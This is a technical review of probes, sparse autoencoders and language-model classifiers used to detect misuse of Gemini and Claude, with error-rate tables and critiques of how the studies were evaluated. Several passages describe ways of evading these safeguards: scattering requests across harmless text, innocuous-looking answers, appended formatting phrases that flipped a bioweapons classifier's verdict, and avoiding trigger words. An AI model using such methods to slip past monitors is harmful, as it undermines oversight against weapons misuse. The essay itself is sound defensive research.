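Adding harmless tokens to a prompt can raise its maximum score but never lower it. If each ordinary token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the detector, a prompt of 1,000 such tokens would trigger it about 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 about 59% of the time. In tests of real probes, one that used hard-max pooling in both training and testing missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.76% of long ordinary prompts. A version with twice as many heads flagged 82.14% of those ordinary prompts.

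Rolling-window pooling is a compromise. The probe computes an attention-weighted average over each run of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average. For one head, the average for the window that ends at token t is

Aₜ = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ), summed over the 10 tokens up to t

In the example above, a window inside the harmful passage averages 5 regardless of the prompt's length. If a single stray token scores 5 and its nine neighbours each score −1, all with equal attention weight, the window averages only −0.4, whereas hard-max pooling would return 5. The team chose a rolling-window probe of this kind for its further experiments.

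Both attention and rolling-window probes are practical on a million tokens because neither has to store the earlier activations. An attention probe can update its average as each token arrives. If Z is the sum of the weights so far, including the new token, then

new average = old average + (exp(q·y) / Z) × (v·y − old average)

Suppose two tokens each have weight 1 and score −1, and a third has weight 20 and score 4. The third token brings the total weight Z to 22 and moves the average from −1 to −1 + (20/22) × 5, or about 3.5. The probe keeps two numbers per head, Z and the average. A rolling window needs only the last 10 scores and the highest average so far.

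### Results on the nine test sets

Some of the main results are below. "Flagged" columns give false positive rates, and "missed" columns give false negative rates.

| Detector | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 19.67% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
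| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.11% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 33.87% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe (rolling window) | 1.23% | 11.48% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 3.28% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Hard-max probe | 7.76% | 3.28% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 44.78% | 5.35% |
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 8.20% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.55% | 75.41% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 14.15% | 8.63% |

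The language models Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro were instructed to classify the prompts. The selected probe caught as many short attacks as Flash and more of the long ones, using a tiny fraction of the computation. It missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.74% for Flash and 70.48% for the mean linear probe. It did much worse than Flash on disguised attacks and on attacks over several turns, missing 26.25% of the latter compared with Flash's 13.51%. A rolling window responds to a suspicious passage wherever it appears, but a story or a gradual conversation may contain no passage that looks suspicious out of context.

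The moving-average linear probe, a type that had done well in Anthropic's 2025 comparison, missed fewer disguised attacks than Flash but flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations, so its low miss rate is misleading. Some of these percentages are based on few examples. The error rates for multi-turn hard negatives are consistent with a set of 61 examples, on which the selected probe would have made 7 mistakes and Flash 12.

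The researchers also searched for probe designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and rediscovered hard-max pooling early on. Its final design had an overall error of 2.53%, about the same as the selected probe's. This result may be slightly optimistic, because the search used feedback from some long prompts that the researchers had reserved for testing the other probes. They doubt this mattered much, because the design also did well on a different model and unrelated data.

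On the unrelated data from the 113-dataset study, the plain attention probe ranked at or near the top. The training and test examples in that data came from the same source, with no extreme change in length between them. A developer who expects live prompts to resemble the training prompts would therefore have little reason to prefer a rolling window.

### How far to trust the overall ranking

The overall error is a weighted average of the error rates:

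overall error = Σ(weight × error rate) / Σ(weights)

False positives on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, false negatives 5, and false positives on hard negatives 2. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so even a small false positive rate on ordinary prompts would affect many more people than a large miss rate. The researchers accept an occasional false alarm on a security question.

These weights don't reproduce the published totals. Applying them to all nine error rates, with a weight of 50 for each of the two sets of ordinary prompts, gives about 3.1% for Flash instead of 2.04%, 4.2% for the selected probe instead of 2.64%, and 12.3% for the mean linear probe instead of 6.18%. The three rank in the same order either way.

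The researchers also write that one of their probes, a rolling-window probe with hard-max pooling at test time, outperforms all the language models, but their table lists it at 2.50%, behind both Flash and Pro. With the recalculated totals it would beat Pro, at about 3.6% to 4.1%, but still not Flash.

The choice of weights matters more than these discrepancies. An earlier version of the metric gave false negatives a weight of 1. When the team chose new thresholds for that version, the selected probe had an overall error of 0.88%, against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. It did so by flagging less, and it missed 69.61% of disguised attacks. The researchers changed the weight because the miss rates were so high. Whether a probe beats a language model here depends on how harmful the company considers a missed attack compared with a false alarm.

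The ranking also depends on chance, because a probe's training starts from random values set by a number called a seed, and different seeds give different probes. The team trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest error on the validation data. This lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical seed. Changing the design had a larger effect. With typical seeds, the test error was 2.5% for the best design and 6.4% for the mean linear probe.

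The published error bars are wide, and those of most probes and cascades overlap. The error bars for probes estimate how much the result would change if the team trained the probe with another 100 seeds and picked the best, while those for language models estimate how much it would change with another test set of the same size. The probes' error bars therefore leave out the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of prompts.

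When the researchers simulated the choice among 100 seeds many times, the selected probe beat both linear probes every time, but it beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The results are strong evidence for better pooling on long prompts, but they don't establish which of the leading designs is best.

### Adding a language model for uncertain cases

The researchers got their lowest error by combining a probe with Flash in a cascade. The cascade accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends it to Flash if the score is in between.

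To choose the thresholds, the team imagined sending every prompt to Flash and then handing prompts back to the probe, starting with those the probe scored highest and lowest. Each step saves one call to Flash and changes the total error on the validation data by a known amount. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe is right where Flash is wrong. Taking the steps that add the least error first gives the lowest error for each number of calls to Flash.

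The best combination sent about 8% of prompts to Flash (one passage in the study's appendix gives 3%), and sending more raised the error. The team chose this point from a curve plotted on the test data, which may make the cascade look slightly better than it is, but they don't consider this a problem because only one setting varied.

A company could also switch at random between two pairs of thresholds to meet an exact budget. The researchers advise against this for detecting misuse, since an attacker could resend the same prompt until the system let it through.

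### Anthropic's move to whole exchanges

Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the chatbot's answer. Testers found two general ways around it: scattering a harmful request across harmless-looking material, and getting the model to word its answer so that it looked innocent without the prompt. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes exchange classifiers, which assess the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. They are meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because they also assess the answer, their scores aren't directly comparable with Google DeepMind's.

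Anthropic paid people to attack four systems, one after another. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer automatically rated at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
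| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Compute is given relative to the system in the top row. The third system screens exchanges with a language model about a third the size of the second-stage classifier and passes on about 10% of them. If the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first stage uses about 0.33 and the second adds 0.10 on average, so the small model accounts for 77% of the total. A probe accurate enough to take over the screening could remove nearly all of the small model's share.

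### Training a probe to watch an answer as it appears

Anthropic's probe scores every token, but its training labels cover only whole exchanges. Two conversations might begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only the first then turn to weapons. Ordinary training would label every token of the first conversation "harmful" and every token of the second "harmless". The probe would learn to give the shared opening a probability of harm of about 0.5, although nothing in it is dangerous.

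The researchers made two changes. During training they replaced each token's score with the average over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't dominate. They also weighted the loss at each position by how harmful the probe judged it. With z̄ₜ as the smoothed score at token t and y as the label for the exchange,

weightₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄/τ)

loss = Σ weightₜ × (ordinary loss for label y at token t)

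The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the team set it to 1. If an exchange has three positions with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3, their weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998.

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss, because the probe scored the end as harmful. If the exchange is harmless, the same scores produce three times the loss they would under equal weights. This larger penalty for false alarms suits a live system, where one false alarm stops the rest of an answer. Scoring every position as harmless still produces a large loss when the exchange is harmful. If all three positions scored −4, they would have equal weights and the loss would be 4.02.

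McKenzie and colleagues had used a related softmax method, but theirs weights the tokens' scores to produce one prediction for the whole text. In Anthropic's ablation tests, which remove one component at a time, smoothing and weighting each helped, and using both worked best. In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, so it needs to store only one number.

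Anthropic's probe reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at once, whereas Google DeepMind's probes read a single layer halfway through Gemini. The team tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work wasn't in the training data, setting each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe, and probes on fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe beat the smaller of two language-model classifiers and nearly matched the larger, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions, a serious drawback for a detector that will screen questions from chemists and biologists.

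Using every layer still takes little compute. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Storing the activations is more inconvenient, because moving them to and from ordinary storage took far longer than recomputing them. Anthropic therefore recomputes them during training, while Google DeepMind, which has only one layer to store, saves them to disk.

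### What the probe adds to a separate classifier

Anthropic's researchers then combined pairs of detectors by averaging their scores:

combined score = α × score₁ + (1 − α) × score₂

The probe and the Haiku classifier together allowed far fewer attacks than either did alone. Averaging the two language-model classifiers helped much less, even though the smaller one costs far more to run than the probe. This seems to be because the probe's mistakes are more independent. Its ranking of the attacks agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two language models' rankings agreed with each other.

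The team chose α for each pair by its results on the test set, which somewhat inflates the score of every combination. But equal weights were close to the best for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the improvement from combining them doesn't depend on careful tuning. That improvement is stronger support for probes than a comparison of separate scores, because a probe slightly less accurate than the best classifier can still be useful if it catches attacks the classifier misses.

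The production system uses the probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. For these it computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

An exchange with a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 would get a combined score of 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so a negative classifier score can outweigh a probe score that indicates harm. The reverse can also happen when the probe score is high and the classifier score is only slightly negative. In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the probe escalated about 5.5% of it.

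### Two sets of published figures

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared with two different sets of headline results. Its abstract in the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations gives a 5.4-fold reduction in compute and a refusal rate of 0.036%. The preprint and the conference's published proceedings, where the paper has a slightly different subtitle, give a 40-fold reduction and 0.05%.

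The two savings figures are for different systems. Both are measured against the single exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four systems, which uses 150% as much compute as the earlier generation. The cascade of two language models uses 27.8%, a 5.4-fold saving, and the cascade with a probe uses 3.5%, a saving of about 43-fold. Replacing the small language model with a probe accounts for roughly an eightfold saving. Much of the rest came from newer models and better engineering, since the updated second-stage classifier alone needed a third as much compute. The refusal rate rose slightly with the probe, from 0.036% to 0.050%.

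Anthropic's blog post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, for which the company published a rate of 0.38% in 2025. Anthropic's reimplementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and 0.05% is about a third lower than that. The rates come from different periods and partly from different chatbots, so small differences may have nothing to do with the detectors.

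The evidence on attacks is encouraging but weaker than the rates suggest. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe and found one high-risk vulnerability. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all eight questions. At the rate measured for the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding one doesn't show that the probe made the system more robust. It does suggest that the system with the probe, which uses much less compute, isn't drastically less robust. Paid testers had also failed to find a universal jailbreak in the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme later found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

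Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final answer. The live attacks tested the probe and the Haiku classifier together, so they can't show how well the probe would resist attacks by itself. They still go further than the company's 2025 experiments, which included no attacks on a system with a probe.

### What developers say they deploy

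Google DeepMind says its findings informed the misuse probes now running in public versions of Gemini. But its published error rates come from test sets and don't measure how often those probes flag real users.

Anthropic gives figures from live traffic but describes the trial in two ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls the month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a shadow deployment, which usually means that a system scores real conversations without acting on the scores, and gives 0.05% as the share of all queries flagged. If some of those queries were harmful, the false positive rate would be lower than 0.05%. In its blog post, Anthropic calls the same month a deployment and gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. It estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

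According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI's 2025 system cards describe a different kind of cascade. A fast classifier first checks whether the conversation concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines those that do. Anthropic's probe instead screens for harmful exchanges from the start. A topic filter would escalate a biology student's homework along with a weapons request, and the second stage would have to distinguish them.

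## Whether probes detect intent or surface wording

A company that deploys a probe mainly needs it to catch attacks, but some researchers also conclude from high scores that the model represents harmful intent and that the probe has found this representation. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to fit a direction for each of 12 small models. The directions had a mean AUROC of 0.982 on a test set that included prompts from sources not used in training.

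But prompts from different sources also differ in wording and format. Every prompt in AdvBench, the source of the harmful training prompts, ends with a full stop, while most of the harmless prompts from Alpaca don't. A classifier that checked only punctuation could separate the two sets almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed the final punctuation before training, but other accidental cues are harder to notice.

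### Unfamiliar sources and reworded prompts

Wang and colleagues tested how much probes depend on such cues. They trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on the last token's final-layer activations in seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from one of two collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

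| Test prompts | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the training sources | Both | 98.8% to 100% |
| Dolly | Harmless | 79.2% to 95.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 0.0% to 30.5% |
| AdvBench | Harmful | 0.4% to 43.4% |

Accuracy depends on the threshold, but a threshold set too high can't fully explain these results. Lowering it would solve the problem only if the new harmful prompts still scored above the harmless ones. One probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts but none of the HarmBench prompts. Those Dolly prompts scored above every HarmBench prompt, so the AUROC for the two sets can't be higher than 0.898.

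The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts to change the form of the request, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

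This is strong evidence that these probes relied on the form of a request, but weaker evidence that they had learned nothing about harm. Their training data contained few harmless prompts in the same form, so training did little to make them distinguish form from content. The replacements could also be strange, since the instructions to GPT-4o gave "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money". Paraphrasing may also have made the prompts resemble Alpaca in other ways.

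As a text-only baseline, the researchers used naive Bayes, which estimates a label from how often each word or short sequence of words appears in each class. Its accuracy was 84% to 100%, and above 95% for most combinations of datasets. This baseline has a similar purpose to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, because it shows how high a classifier can score without using what the model represents. These scores are only for prompts from the same sources as the training data. They show that wording was enough to separate the classes, but not that the probes used the same words.

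In a test at different layers, probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, already reached 94% to 98% on familiar prompts. This also suggests that the probes detect surface wording rather than intent.

Wang and colleagues (*Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, July 2026) asked three of the chat models directly whether prompts were safe. Each model classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly in AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. The models could therefore recognise harm when asked, but the information may not have already been present, in a form a linear probe could use, at the token the probes read.

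### Removing the predictive words

*The Illusion of Intent*, an abstract in the 2026 programme of the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes linear probes as sophisticated keyword counters. It reports that the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several language models when the researchers removed highly predictive words. The abstract does not specify whether the work is a main-conference or workshop paper.

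An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probe's ranking had reversed, since a probe with no signal would have an AUROC of about 0.5. Anyone who knew this could reverse the scores and get a detector with an AUROC above 0.90. Llorente-Saguer makes this correction for directions fitted without labels, reporting the higher of AUROC and 1 − AUROC.

What the result means depends on how the removal changed the scores in each class, and the abstract has no separate figures for them. Here are some possibilities, with invented scores for two harmful and two harmless prompts:

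| Effect of removing words | Harmful | Harmless | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompts) | 3, 2 | −2, −3 | 1.0 |
| Scores no longer differ by class | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0.5 |
| Harmful prompts score lower | −4, −5 | −2, −3 | 0.0 |
| Harmless prompts score higher | 3, 2 | 5, 4 | 0.0 |

Harmful prompts could score below the harmless ones if the researchers removed words such as "steal" and "poison", and the probe scored the remaining words lower than an ordinary harmless prompt. Harmless prompts could score above the harmful ones if the researchers removed words such as "recipe" that had kept their scores low. Either outcome would confirm that the probe depends heavily on particular words. But if the researchers removed many more words from one class than from the other, the damage to the text might also have affected the scores.

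Removing words can also remove the evidence of intent. Without "steal" and "password", "Help me steal my grandmother's bank password" becomes "Help me my grandmother's bank". A person couldn't tell that the original request was harmful, so we shouldn't expect a probe to detect it. The drop from 1.0 therefore doesn't show by itself that the probe was using the wrong evidence, and the reversal needs a separate explanation.

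### Prompts with the same alarming words

A better test uses pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary. In *The Illusion of Intent*, such a test exposed further weaknesses in standard probes. The researchers propose training on such pairs and report a substantial improvement, but call this a preliminary pilot study.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives more detailed results for a similar test. It uses XSTest, which has 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, with alarming words in both classes. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process and another asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups by type and tested probes on each group after training them on the other seven.

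The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931. Four simple classifiers used only the text, and the best of them, which counted short sequences of characters, reached 0.728. The probes must therefore have used information that these classifiers did not capture.

Tsatsos then took probes trained on XSTest and tested them on 2,474 prompts from other sources. The probes' lead over the best text classifier ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

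Probes also did better than text-only methods at identifying the capability a query requires when the wording was deceptive. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports that probes were correct on 79% of 220 such queries, against about 62% for two text-only methods. Probes in general therefore detect more than keywords, though a particular probe may still rely on keywords if they predict its training labels.

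### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The results of a test on unfamiliar sources depend on which sources the researchers choose. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a workshop paper from the security company Zenity, uses leave-one-dataset-out testing. For each dataset, Fomin trains a new probe on all the others and tests it on the one left out.

Suppose there are four datasets, two harmful (blunt commands and role-play) and two harmless (emails and quiz questions). A random split puts prompts from all four in both the training and the test data, so a probe can get every answer right by learning which dataset each prompt comes from. If the researcher leaves the emails out of training, the only harmless prompts left are quiz questions, and a probe that has learned to treat everything else as harmful will flag every email. If the researcher trained four probes, each with a different dataset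 left out, and they got 90%, 70%, 20% and 100% right on the datasets they hadn't seen, the average would be 70%, even if a probe got 100% on the random split.

Fomin used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts and merged two of them for this test. The datasets include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material an AI system processes, such as an email. On Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 when it was tested on a dataset left out of its training. Across four models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

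These totals may overstate how much worse the probes ranked prompts. Each dataset's scores come from a separately trained probe, and one probe may give higher scores overall than another. Pooling the scores would then put some prompts in the wrong order even if each probe ranked its own dataset perfectly. Pooling can't be the only cause of the worse ranking, though, because AUROC was as low as 0.655 within individual datasets that contained both classes.

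On harmful requests, the probe did worse than two language-model classifiers. One was Llama Guard, which Meta trained to moderate chatbot conversations, and the other was Llama 3.1 8B itself, instructed to label each prompt safe or unsafe.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Caught by the probe at the same false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 69.7% | 6.8% | n/a |
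| Llama Guard | 97.4% | 3.0% | 63.9% |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8% | 4.4% | 67.0% |

Llama Guard was trained to detect this kind of request, and no one withheld similar prompts from its training, as Fomin did for the probe. The prompted model is a more informative comparison because the probe used the same model's activations. At equal false positive rates, the prompted model caught about 19 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the probe did.

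Which detector did better depended on the kind of attack. At a false positive rate of 3.5%, the probe caught 68.2% of prompt injections in emails and other material, while Llama caught 46.0% with the best usable set of instructions.

The probe's 69.7% also combines two very different results. It caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, though both consist of harmful requests. When Fomin left both datasets out of training at once, the detection rate for harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on one had helped the probe recognise the other.

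Moving the probe from the token that closes the user's message to the last formatting token also raised detection on HarmBench, to 65.0%. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last formatting token cluster by whether the model will refuse, so the probe may have used information about refusal.

### Why the shortcuts are hard to remove

Fomin trained another classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from, and it was 89.1% accurate on raw activations. One possible remedy is to delete the directions that reveal the source, but when Fomin removed 16 of them, the harm probe's accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions for source and harm seem to overlap, so deleting the source directions also removes some information about harm.

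Fomin also used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for shortcuts, by measuring how much each latent's weight depended on any one dataset:

retention = smallest value of (weight with one dataset left out / weight with all datasets)

A latent's retention is the fraction of its weight that remains when one dataset is left out, so a latent whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.5 has a retention of 0.25. Fomin classed latents with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, and 14 of the 50 latents with the largest weights on Llama met this definition. Removing the shortcuts changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other latents carried the same information. Retention can help find suspicious cues, but deleting those cues doesn't make the probe generalise.

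SAE probes had mixed results against linear probes. On Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.838 on unseen datasets, well below the linear probe's 0.912. On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe was more accurate than the linear probe (76.2% against 68.3%), a rare result in favour of SAE probes under distribution shift. But accuracy depends on the threshold, so the Gemma figures don't show whether the SAE probe also ranked prompts better.

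### Asking the model to classify first

If models recognise harm when asked, asking them about a prompt before probing might make their judgement available to the probe. Tillman and Mossing found that adding such a question helped. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of the question produced the improvement. They added short texts after the user's prompt and trained linear probes on the last token's activations. They held out one dataset at a time and compared each of the nine datasets with harmful prompts against the same pool of harmless prompts.

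The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, compared with adding no text:

| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| "Read the message carefully" (paraphrased) | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

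Asking the model for a classification usually improved the ranking, and the labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", although nothing told the model what A and B meant. The improvement therefore can't come from the model following an explicit instruction to assess harm. David and Fomin suggest that the request to classify may make many properties of a prompt easier to detect, or may lead a safety-trained model to consider harm specifically. Repeating the experiment with a label unrelated to safety would help distinguish these explanations.

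Naming the real classes was more useful at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the malicious-or-benign question increased the share of attacks caught on Llama by 19.6 percentage points, while the A-or-B question reduced it by 8.4. These figures varied a lot between datasets, but the malicious-or-benign question did better than the A-or-B question on all nine.

The question improved generalisation but didn't fully restore it. For HarmBench on Llama, AUROC rose from 0.809 to 0.911, but the probe still caught only 44.8% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, up from 24.2%. David and Fomin say they don't claim that their probe detects true harmfulness.

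### Detecting harm without representing the concept

More varied training data probably help too. Wang and colleagues and Fomin both trained probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues used one source of harmful prompts, and their probes caught 15% to 42% of AdvBench and 8% to 29% of HarmBench. Fomin trained on 16 other datasets, and his probes caught 91% and 43% while flagging fewer of Dolly's harmless prompts. The studies used different classifiers and prompt samples, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. The kind of variety also matters. In Google DeepMind's Gemini study, the attention probe handled long attacks only after training on long prompts.

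Wording can be a legitimate signal for a probe to use. Asking how to launder money is good evidence of harmful intent, and a human moderator would use it too. The phrase "how to make a" is weak evidence because it is equally common in harmless requests, such as those for recipes. Relying on wording causes errors when the words don't reflect intent in the usual way, such as when a programmer asks how to kill a process or a fraudster asks for a friendly message that appears to come from a bank.

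In a cascade, where a language model reviews only the prompts that a probe flags, the language model can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses. A probe that depends on familiar wording could still be useful on ordinary traffic, but an attacker who learned which words to avoid could get past it. A company can measure how often the probe fails on ordinary traffic and against such attackers without knowing what the probe's direction represents.

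Showing that a model represents harmful intent takes more evidence than showing that a probe is useful. The probe should keep working when the wording changes, and changing the model's activations along the probe's direction should change which prompts the model classifies as harmful, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' intervention.

A high score doesn't show that a probe has found a unique direction. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions at the same layer with two pooling rules, and the directions were about 73° apart (a cosine of roughly 0.3). Each still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when tested with the other's pooling rule, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore describes each direction as specific to how it was extracted, but still argues that harmful intent is reliably recoverable.

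### Why a near-perfect score can also be correct

Google DeepMind's linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on its shifted harmful-intent test. This is consistent with the failures in the other studies because the team had trained on hard negatives and removed formatting differences between its sources, whereas Wang and colleagues deliberately used the kinds of datasets on which earlier probes had scored well.

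The metrics also measure different things, since AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, while Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed one. If a probe gives new harmful prompts scores of −1 and −2 and harmless ones −5 and −6, its AUROC is 1.0, but a threshold of zero misses every harmful prompt. This is a risk on unfamiliar data, because the best threshold in Fomin's experiments varied from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

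The change of source in the Google DeepMind test was probably mild as well. Its harmful requests came from HarmBench in training and AdvBench in testing. Fomin found that activations for these two datasets are unusually close together, and that probes trained with HarmBench detect most AdvBench requests. A probe can therefore transfer almost perfectly between them and still fail on harmful requests from a less similar source.

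## Finding unlabelled problems, and the dispute over the right test

A linear probe needs labels, so researchers can't use it to look for a problem they haven't thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labels, and a person who reads through the latents active on a set of prompts may notice something unexpected. Researchers who gave up on SAE probes as detectors still expected SAEs to be useful for this kind of search, in both datasets and models.

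### Flaws in training data

Bricken and colleagues found an unexpected latent in their classifier for bioweapons prompts. It was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as a request for 2,000 words with headers in italics, and its large negative weight pushed prompts towards the label "harmless". In three of the synthetic datasets, the latent was active on 10% to 15% of prompts, and a strong majority of its activity was on harmless ones. The classifier had learned a spurious correlation between formatting instructions and harmlessness.

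When the researchers removed the latent and retrained the classifier, it did worse on several synthetic test sets and about the same on prompts written by people. Those synthetic sets apparently contained the same accidental pattern. A team that relied only on the synthetic scores would have kept the flaw.

The researchers then used the latent to design an attack. They took three phrases that strongly activated it, including a request for an abstract of at most 150 words with keywords in italics, and added each one to the end of 300 harmful prompts. The SAE classifier had rated the original prompts harmful, but it rated almost all of the 900 altered ones harmless. The classifier trained on raw activations made the same mistake, so it had evidently learned the same cue, although nobody could have read that from its weights.

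For comparison, the researchers looked for an attack using the raw activations. They took the individual coordinates with the largest weights and read the examples on which these were highest. This led them to try polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which had little effect on either classifier. This shows that latents are easier to read than single coordinates, but single coordinates are a weak baseline. Reading the prompts that the whole linear probe rated most harmless would have been a fairer comparison.

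Latents also exposed flaws in other datasets, such as the question marks that appeared only in Google DeepMind's harmless prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that about 25% of the labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were wrong, according to a vote of language models. They also found a punctuation cue in a dataset for telling AI-written text from human writing.

Ordinary probes could also reveal such flaws, so these discoveries didn't require SAEs. If a probe can't memorise every wrong label, some of its predictions will differ from those labels. If it confidently predicts a different label for 50 of 1,000 sentences, a person can read those 50 and will probably find many of the errors. To find an accidental cue, the person can run the probe on unrelated text and read the passages that score highest. If they all end with the same punctuation mark, the probe has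 probably learned to rely on it. For the harmful-intent data, counting the question marks in each class would have been enough to reveal the cue.

SAEs may still save time, because each latent comes with a description, so people don't have to work out what 20 passages have in common. Bricken and colleagues add that word counts miss more abstract patterns. Academic style is a plausible example, since people can ask for it in many different words. A direct test would give two groups of people the same flawed datasets, provide one group with latents and the other with ordinary probes, and count how many flaws each group found in an hour.

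### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most of the disagreement about SAEs comes from mixing up two uses. In probing, steering and unlearning, the user names a concept in advance, such as dogs, flattery or biosecurity, and the method detects or changes it. SAEs have mostly done worse than simpler methods on these tasks. In discovery, the user doesn't know the concept in advance and uses the method to find it, and they think SAEs are especially powerful for this.

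They call a concept "unknown" when the researcher can't say beforehand that it will answer the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks. The researcher can run an SAE on thousands of headlines, measure how well each latent predicts clicks, and read the descriptions of the most predictive ones. A linear probe trained on the same clicks might predict them just as well without helping the researcher understand why some headlines get more.

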